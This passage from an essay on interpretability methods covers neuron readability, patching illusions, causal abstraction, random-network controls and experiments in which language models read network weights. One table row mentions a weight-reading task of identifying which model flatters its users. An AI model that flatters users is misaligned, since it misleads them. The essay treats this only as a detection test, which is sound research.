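| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
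| Ordinary story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models did much better, and about a quarter of their most influential weights passed the strictest test. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, but the strict figures better indicate how many explanations hold up. In the last row, the language model made 100 attempts per weight and found an apparently good explanation for 12% of Pythia's weights, but almost none of these explanations held up.

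Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models have no rule that passes. The OpenAI model in this test kept about one weight in a hundred, so the results don't cover Gao and colleagues' sparsest networks.

### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Dictionaries and decompositions are worth using only if the network's own neurons are a poor basis. In the past year, several groups have challenged the view that they are, which had been common since the early 2020s. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders.

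Cammarata, who helped find the car-and-dog circuit, now rejects its original interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that nothing later in the network reads the car feature back out of the dog units, though the superposition account would require this, and that nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. Cammarata attributes the messy last layers to flaws in the network's design. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

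Cammarata offers another explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. During training, a neuron can begin to detect things related to what it already detects. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think this combination was arbitrary.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent models, activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs may have different jobs, so counting them separately makes single jobs more common. Cammarata warns that the estimate also depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. For example,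 a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

Outgoing weights provide a more direct test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which is its activation multiplied by a fixed list of outgoing weights called its projective field. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs seem unrelated until you see the output, and an automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name. The 1988 shape-from-shading network also showed that a neuron's inputs can be a poor guide to its function.

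Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This is strong evidence that neurons don't routinely write arbitrary mixtures. It doesn't quite establish one concept per neuron, because "John" is one word for two unrelated people, and an analyst could count it as one concept or two. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

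The weights themselves could fit both views. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression more and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This division agrees with the algebra of arbitrary bases, since a nonlinear function ties neurons to their axes and the residual stream mostly has no such function. Linsefors also notes that Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are neurons. Their model has 12,288 neurons but only about 10,000 subcomponents, including those for attention. However, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents combined two unrelated computations, so the count may be too low.

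A network can remain hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the strong activations that remain, which are also the ones people and language models can describe best.

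inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. So each neuron may have a sensible label while the explanation of a single prediction still involves hundreds of thousands of them. The post argues that this makes large models less clean, but it measures only how many neurons matter and doesn't test Cammarata's claim about what they mean.

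The neuron studies still need a person or a model to put what a neuron represents into words. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate neurons and write descriptions, and they acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Given a description, a second language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. The description "Colorado" would do well on that test even if the neuron also responded to tornadoes, provided passages about tornadoes were rare. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a similarity search picked neurons for detecting harmful text, using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions and the tokens their outgoing weights promote. The chosen neurons usually did better than keyword search and worse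 than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

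## Tests that can show an interpretation to be wrong

A wrong label can pass an easy test. In a harder test, the result depends on the network, so the analyst can't work it out from the label or the task alone. The main options are to change something inside the network, repeat the analysis on a network that has learned nothing, or try the label on new inputs.

### Removing and swapping

An analyst could intervene on Hinton's generation unit by asking the family network for Colin's father while giving the unit the activation it has for Victoria, who is one generation older. In this network, that means replacing a single weight. If later layers use the unit to work out the answer's generation, the output should move away from James and towards the grandfathers. Labelling the unit "generation" doesn't guarantee this shift, because the other five person units might supply the same information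 and keep the answer the same.

If the answer did shift, that would be good evidence that the unit plays a causal role. It would be weaker evidence for the exact label, because "age" and "row in the printed tree" put the 24 people in the same order as "generation" does, so the result would fit all three labels.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two prompts for a language model. The analyst runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores the activation of one component, and then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the usual one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component helps it recall where landmarks are.

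Removing a component altogether is simpler, but the result is hard to interpret if the output doesn't change. Language models sometimes have backup components that become active only when another component is missing, so the output can stay the same even though the removed component is normally responsible for it.

### An intervention that works by another route

In a modern network, the labelled part is often a direction in a layer's activity and not a single unit. Patching along a direction v, which has length 1, changes only the amount of v. If h(A) and h(B) are the layer's activity on two inputs, the patched activity for input B is

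h(B) + (v · h(A) − v · h(B)) v.

Makelov and colleagues show that such a patch can have exactly the predicted effect even when the network doesn't use that direction. Their smallest example is a linear network with one input, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are 1, 0 and 1, and the weights out of them are 0, 2 and 1. An input of x produces hidden activations of x, 0 and x, and an output of x. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

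Suppose the input is 1 and the analyst patches in activity from an input of 5:

| What the analyst patches | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| First unit | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second unit | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit. It uses the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, which is otherwise always off. An analyst who had labelled this direction "the input" would take the result as confirming the label.

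Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this example is partly artificial. A linear layer has no special axes, and after a suitable rotation the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. In a real language model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, so the problem is harder to dismiss as a choice of axes.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. If a prompt mentions Mary and John going shopping and then breaks off just as John is giving milk to someone, the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to attention heads and found no significant contribution from the MLP block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched that block with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They measured how far each patch reduced the model's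 preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that the preference had gone:

| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| The direction they found in it | 46.7% |
| That direction without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% |

The large effect of this one direction is odd, because replacing the entire block slightly helps the model. The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. The search could combine one of these with a direction that is normally inactive. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar disconnected part was removed. Repeating a patch without its disconnected part is therefore a useful check.

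Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition seems right, because an earlier layer can write a genuine feature partly along directions that a later layer ignores. But the block in GPT-2 still needs explaining. It might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but such cancellation would probably have to occur in every MLP block between components that communicate, which Makelov and colleagues find implausible.

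### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching to a whole algorithm. Suppose a network takes two pairs of objects as input and must output "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. To test whether the network does this, the analyst takes two inputs and replaces an intermediate answer in the algorithm's run on one, such as whether the second pair matches, with the answer from its run on the other. The analyst makes the corresponding swap in the network's activity and checks whether the network and the algorithm then give the same output. The share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

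The analyst may transform the activity, using an alignment map, before choosing the corresponding part. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. The proof assumes, among other fairly mild conditions, that each input leaves a different pattern in every layer and that every output can be reached from some pattern in every layer. These two conditions suggest why the proof works, since a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate answers itself, and return a pattern that leads to the required output.

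This also happens in practice. On the task with Mary and John, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task. However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data.

One reply is that researchers should restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that an unrestricted map may be enough to say that a network implements an algorithm. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. If a child uses the two-step algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, we would expect the child to compare pairs of arrows too, once the child can tell "up" from "down". If the child fails, the internal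 state we labelled "same" represents at most sameness within a limited domain.

This gives researchers a reason to prefer some maps, but it doesn't determine which. Sutter and colleagues noticed that, during training, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did. This inclined them to trust linear maps more, but they said they couldn't justify the intuition formally.

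Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions to make the gender of a sentence's subject control its verb in the language model Pythia-1b, as though English required "the man is" but "the woman are". Such a rule would not help a model predict English text. The map had connected a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects to an unrelated direction that makes the verb plural.

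Their other main example is more worrying because the label is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one because the units add up to 11. The researchers found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to represent this carry. Patching in activity from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and patches of this kind usually worked. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Backup components might explain the small drop.

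In a second check, which is harder to explain away, the researchers could use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which ordinary addition never requires. Like a control task for a probe, this shows how easily the method finds something that shouldn't be there. The successful patch is therefore no longer good evidence that the model represents the carry, though the model may still do so in some other way.

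### Many explanations of one small network

Even when an explanation gets a perfect score, a different one might score just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

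A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then answer 1 if the first is true and the second false. Or it could compute "A without B" and "B without A", then answer 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same output, but their steps differ. When both inputs are 1, for example, the two intermediate answers are both true in the first method and both false in the second.

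Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by intervention and found perfect matches for both. The 159 matches were in different parts of the network or divided up its activity in different ways. They also started from the network instead of an algorithm, and found 85 circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network deleted. They then listed the logical steps that each circuit's units could stand for, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

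More than one label can fit the same hidden unit. Suppose a unit has two inputs, A and B, and its activation is 0 when both are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. If we count any activation above 0.25 as "true", the unit computes "A or B". If we raise the cut-off to 0.75, it computes "A and B". Both labels fit the activations, but both leave out that the activation is proportional to the number of inputs that are on.

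The problem grew with the size of the network. As each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts probably make the disagreement look worse than it is. Some of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two, and a circuit that can compute XOR by itself isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on. A stricter test would also require showing that the parts left out make no difference, using removals like those Bushnaq and colleagues used when splitting up weights. But these points don't explain why the two algorithms both passed the intervention test.

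Whether having several explanations matters depends on their purpose. For predicting or controlling the network's behaviour, any explanation that succeeds may be good enough. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. But someone who labels a particular hidden unit also claims to know where the network carries out a particular step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not in general establish where a network represents a variable.

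### Networks that have learned nothing

Another test is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Labels that do equally well there can't be evidence of learning. Kolen applied this test to clusters in 1994. In a more recent example, nonlinear maps achieved perfect scores on language models with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied it to sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries researchers train to find features. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they gave the trained model a new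 random embedding for each occurrence of a token, even a repeated one.

For each dictionary, a language model wrote a label for each of 100 sampled features. The language model was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The smallest random models scored relatively badly.

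The labels for the random models were not necessarily wrong. A random network still gives each token its own pattern of activity, so a dictionary can find a feature that responds to a single word, and a label naming that word will be accurate. To see how far the features went beyond single words, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each one:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. It tended to be lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex from layer to layer.

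A high score therefore shows that a label predicts when a feature is active, but not that training produced the feature. This matters most for labels that name a single word, and less for those covering many different words in similar contexts. Entropy is only a rough guide because a feature that responds to an arbitrary mixture of tokens would also have high entropy. Random networks don't always do so well, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random models, one on single-layer language models and another on models trained on chess games.

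### Predictions on new inputs

The marked-token test also shows how labels are usually scored. Someone writes a label from one set of passages, and a person or language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in another set. In an older version, the person or model predicts how strong the activation will be at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. The new passages matter because it is easy to write a label that fits the old ones. For example, most of the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for single weights in Pythia-70m failed on new text.

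New passages from the same source may not be enough to test an interpretation. Makelov and colleagues cite research in which the passages that most activated a neuron suggested conflicting labels for it, depending on the dataset.

A label that is too broad can still pass the test. Suppose a feature is active only in passages about tennis, and an analyst labels it "sport". The test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. If 2% of random passages are about other sports, "sport" will wrongly predict activity in about one of the 50 and be right about all the other passages in the test, for an accuracy of 99%. If the analyst replaces the random passages with ones about football and golf, accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

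Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also hides how often the label would be wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a unit labeled "sport" is active only for tennis. If one passage in 1,000 is about tennis and 20 are about other sports, the label predicts activity in 21 passages and is right about one.

A good test therefore needs near misses, and someone has to think of them. An analyst who has never considered "tennis" as a rival to "sport" may not include any football. The analyst's expectations affect which mistakes the test can catch, although the network still determines the result. Penelope's imagined late-born child, Edward, would be a near miss that separates "generation" from "age".

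### What makes an explanation good?

Several explanations can pass the same tests, so we need a way to choose among them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require that an explanation in this field be about the network itself, describe structures that really exist inside it, trace causes from one step to the next, and be falsifiable.

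They also distinguish two ways of being faithful to a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate states also closely match the network's activations at each layer. Both accounts of XOR are behaviourally faithful, so only the second standard could separate them. But to compare "A or B" with an activation of 0.5, a researcher must decide which activations count as "true", and different decisions can favour different accounts.

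Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, stated in terms of the structures the network has learned. The results of Méloux and colleagues make it harder to know when anyone has found that explanation, but they don't refute the claim, because the explanation could exist even if current tests can't identify it.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), draws on the philosophy of science for criteria that could help decide between competing explanations, and uses them to assess four approaches, including clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. It concludes that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws, and unification, which roughly means accounting for different observations in the same way.

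Some of these criteria can replace an analyst's sense of what is plausible. Whether an intervention has the predicted effect depends on the network, not on how sensible the label sounds. Simplicity, though, depends partly on the words available. The upside-down reading of the family trees is complicated in English, but it would be simpler in a language with an everyday word for "clanson". Counting units and connections avoids this difficulty, but Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation. They also doubted that one extra unit justified rejecting a completely different account.

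Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to help people understand. They value explanations that compress many observations into something shorter, but note that a zip file compresses data too, without obviously making it easier to understand. Whether an explanation is understandable depends on its readers, so some of the plausibility judgement remains. Stating the criteria makes that part explicit, and an analyst who states them before examining the network can't quietly change them to suit a favourite label.

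## Language models that read raw weights

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can tell what task a small network has learned from its raw weights, printed as a long list of numbers. They use the term "weight-space programming" for a language model reading and rewriting weights.

Hinton already knew the family trees when he looked at the generation unit, so we can't find out which label he would have chosen without them. A language model can answer the same question many times in fresh conversations, given the weights intact, scrambled or rearranged. We can then compare its answers to see which parts change with the weights and so depend on them. If a part stays the same when it should have changed, it probably comes from the language model itself.

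### What Astra could see and run

The first experiment used four networks that had learned to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, found that the four prompts were identical apart from the weights. Astra couldn't run code, use a calculator or try out the network. It named all four games, with 99% confidence for Breakout.

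The prompts also described the inputs. Each game takes place on a 10 × 10 grid, and the network receives five copies of the grid, one each for the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of the 500 input units therefore had a specific meaning, such as "the agent is in the bottom row, third column".

Other experiments gave Astra more help. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, sorted them by what Takehi and colleagues allowed. These are the ones that involved an existing network:

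| Task | Weights | Could Astra use Python? | Could it run the network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a car | 172,000 | No | No, but it saw one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
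| Find the model that flatters its users | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Improve a language model at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Yes, 50 times | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Honnibal objects that the original post presents these tasks as showing one ability. Only the first three fit the post's phrase "just by looking at the raw weights", and the largest network in those three has 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra wrote programs to analyse the weights, as a human researcher would.

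The evidence also varies in strength. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that three correct choices between two models would happen by chance one time in eight. For the small text models, Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers, so no row or column of any table had a label. Astra still picked the right language out of three in all six attempts, but its stated confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62.

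In the same experiment, Astra had more success identifying the attention heads that copy earlier text. It multiplied weight matrices, the method that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021, and its list matched the copying heads found by measuring the behaviour of all three models. Astra did read this from the weights, but researchers had already worked out what a copying head is and how to recognise one.

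### The board in the first layer

With the inputs labelled, a person can find much of what Astra found in the game networks. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, needed three lines of Python. Each input unit sends 32 weights to the first hidden layer, and the code calculates their combined size:

m = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

Colouring each cell of the grid by m gives a heatmap for each kind of object. In Breakout, the large values for the agent lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. In Pong they form a column, in Freeway a vertical band, and in Pac-Man the corridors of a maze.

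*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) explains why this works. If the agent never enters a cell, the input unit for that cell is always off, so training never corrects its weights and they stay small. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared, which is evidence about the game more than about how the network plays it. This layer also has 500 × 32 = 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights.

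The heatmap avoids some of the difficulties of reading hidden units. Reordering the 32 hidden units, flipping their signs, or rotating the layer's axes leaves m unchanged, and readers don't have to decide what any hidden unit stands for. For the same reason, the heatmap can't show what any hidden unit does.

Goedecke thinks most people would recognise at least three of the games from the heatmaps. A commenter on Hacker News disagreed, which Goedecke put down to unfamiliarity with what such toy games look like. That seems right. The row of large weights is in the network, but a reader has to know Breakout to recognise it as a paddle.

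Astra had to find the same layout in a list of numbers, without plotting anything. *What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) gives some idea of how well it can do this. Eam and Skye wrote out the colour values of a small picture of the jack of spades as one long list, without its width or height. Astra guessed the card correctly, even when they changed the width from 100 pixels to 94. The picture is a standard playing card from Wikipedia, so memory may have helped, but Astra first had to work out how the numbers formed rows.

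Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the original experiment in a three-day sprint. They gave the four game networks three times each to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and both models named the correct game all 12 times. For the three image generators, Astra named the correct shape in 9 of 9 cases and Claude in 8 of 9. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

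The shuffled-weight control shows that the models weren't guessing from the prompt alone. It doesn't show that they had worked out how the networks play, because shuffling also destroys the heatmap, so a reader who looked only at the first layer would pass and fail the same tests.

Weaker models' answers illustrate guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases with intact weights and 4 of 14 with shuffled ones. Given shuffled weights from a game network, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%. The older Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Either model would have looked excellent at reading weights if tested only on the game it named most often.

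Single runs can also mislead. Willison tried a much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on a laptop, and it identified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on the first attempt. Goworek and colleagues found that over 33 runs per game, it was right only 38% of the time. With shuffled weights it was right 15% of the time, so it did get some information from the real weights.

### Three unfamiliar games

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own to find out whether Astra read more than the layout. They kept the grid, input channels and prompt the same. In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the agent hits one by walking to it and choosing the action "do nothing". In the second game, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while the ship fires at it. In the third, the agent stays on the middle row, and the actions "up" and "down" fire shots at targets above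 and below. A shot that misses wraps around the screen and can hit the agent.

Astra saw each network three times:

| Game | Layout it found | Rules of the game | Name it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a square, some dangerous | Missed how the agent hits a mole | Whac-A-Mole, 3 of 3 |
| Asteroid | Moving target on the bottom row, with hazards on the way | Saw that "up" has no effect, missed that the ship fires the hazards | Frogger, 3 of 3 |
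| Shooter | Agent confined to one row | Worked out the shooting in 1 of 3, missed the wrap-around in all | Like Asterix, 2 of 3; a shooting gallery, 1 of 3 |

Astra read the layouts from the weights. Goworek and colleagues also had an earlier Whac-A-Mole network that had much less training and had learned to use only six holes. Astra reported only those six and mistook the game for a treasure hunt. If it had recognised Whac-A-Mole and filled in the missing holes from memory, it would probably have reported nine.

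The rules show the limits of this kind of reading. Astra concluded that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. It also inferred that the agent avoids the "do nothing" action, because that action had the lowest bias. But a low bias also fits an action that is useful only in one situation, such as when the agent is next to a mole. To choose between these explanations, a reader has to trace how the inputs for "agent" and "mole" combine in the hidden layers to raise the action's score, which the heatmap doesn't show.

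The most impressive of the nine runs is the one in which Astra worked out that the agent shoots. Astra reasoned that if the agent never leaves its row, and "up" and "down" still have strong, distinct weights, these actions must do something other than move. It gave this answer 64% confidence and marked it as an inference. In the other two runs on the same weights, it described a game in which the agent catches the targets.

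The name "Frogger" is harder to judge. Astra described a player who steers around moving hazards to reach a target on the bottom row. That description is almost exactly right, and Frogger is a sensible name for such a game. Goworek and colleagues leave open whether Astra was relying on a familiar game or the layouts really are alike. Either way, the name implies a road and a frog that the game doesn't have, and it omits the ship's gun.

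### Networks that somebody wrote

Astra can also write weights. Given the rules and source code of a version of Breakout, it wrote a network of 20,486 weights in one reply, without using code. The network scored 517 points, while a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained for 500 million steps scored 25, though their training settings were probably poor.

The Turing Institute team then asked whether a language model could translate this network back into a program. They gave the network's weights and the game's rules and source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra. Both models could analyse the weights with Python but had instructions not to run the network or simulate the game. Each took a few minutes to write a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 board positions tested.

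The two models also agreed about what the hidden units do, and their account matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the network. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and nothing in the network responds to the bricks. When asked again without any information about the game, both models still wrote programs that reproduced the network's output in every possible board position.

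This would be a nearly perfect reading if Astra's network were like a trained one, but the two kinds of network are very different:

| | Written by Astra | Trained on Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights that are not zero | 4% | Nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | Below 9 |

Only six of the 32 units in Astra's first layer do anything. The next layer has weights as large as several hundred, which switch its units fully on or off, so each behaves like a line in a program. Astra decided what each unit was for before choosing its weights, so a label for a unit can be checked against that purpose. It is hard to find an equally clear standard for a trained network, because nobody chose what each unit was for.

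*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) similarly describes other networks written by language models as programs in network form. In 21 networks that a language model had written for language tasks, 99% of the weights were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. In the study's game-playing networks, a single standard training update removed most of a written network's success.

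Astra does much worse when there is no obvious program to write. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and ordinary training gives 97%. The exact decompilation is strong evidence that language models can read programs written as weights, but weak evidence that they could read a network whose hidden units overlap in function, as they do in most trained networks.

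### Moving the output labels

A language model that gets a label right may have inferred it from the weights or recalled it. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a simple way to separate the two. Ahmed trained small image classifiers, with about 125,000 weights each, and gave all the weights as text to Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools. The prompt identified the three input channels as red, green and blue, but not the dataset or the meaning of any output.

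One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its standard order puts the four vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and the six animals at outputs 2 to 7. Opus named CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence, after correctly finding that the output weights divide the classes into these two groups. In a later run with a different prompt, it named all ten classes correctly.

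The last layer gives each class a score. With h for the activity of the final hidden layer, the score for output k is

sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ,

where wₖ is the list of weights for that output. Ahmed renumbered the outputs by moving each list, with its bias, to a new position. Everything before the last layer stayed the same, and so did the relations between the classes. The network still recognised trucks as well as before, but now reported them at output 7 instead of output 9.

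Reordering the outputs separates structure from naming because names traced from the weights now differ from names recalled from memory. If a reader traces what kind of image raises each score, it should label output 7 "truck", since the truck weights have moved there. If it finds the groups in the weights but recalls the names from the standard list, it will still label output 7 "horse". With the original order, both methods give the same correct answer.

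Opus found the new grouping. It reported that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belong together, and there are 210 ways to pick four outputs out of ten, so this was very unlikely to be luck. But it then said that the groups matched the standard order and used the old names:

| Output | What it stands for after the move | Name in the standard order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
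| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Opus interpreted nine pairs of classes in this network and got all nine wrong. It described outputs 4, 5 and 7 as four-legged animals. CIFAR-10 has four vehicles and six animals, so someone who remembered this could have guessed, without any tracing, that the group of four was the vehicles. Opus reported that the outputs it labelled "cat" and "dog" behaved oddly and counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10, but it did not suggest that the order of the classes might have changed.

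In the run where it named all ten classes correctly, Opus gave a fair account of its method: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which." It added that it had used the standard order to tell, for example, a cat from a dog.

Ahmed also scrambled the weights. Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, but its confidence fell to 45%. It correctly reported that the two groups were missing, but it didn't notice the scrambling and still claimed that the weights indicated natural colour photographs. Ahmed considers this control less informative than moving the labels, because scrambling removes the structure that any reader would need.

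### Trees called "frog"

The mistake was worse with a less familiar dataset. SAT-6 contains satellite images in six classes, such as trees, roads and water, and Ahmed's network classified 99.57% of them correctly. Opus identified the network as a classifier of animal photographs, with 70% confidence.

Opus found some real structure in this network but mislabeled the outputs involved. It described a feature as responding to dark green and raising the score for output 4. The feature does respond to green, though not to darkness, and is most active for images of trees. Output 4 is "trees", but Opus called it "frog". Opus also correctly found that outputs 1 and 3 are closely related, but it called them "cat" and "dog" when they are buildings and roads.

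Tracing one connection correctly identified the output that the green feature supports. The label "frog" was wrong because it relied on the assumption that the outputs were CIFAR-10 animals, though under that assumption it was a sensible choice for something green. All six labels were wrong, even though they fitted together well. This is an unusually clear example of the hermeneutic problem because anyone with the dataset can check each step.

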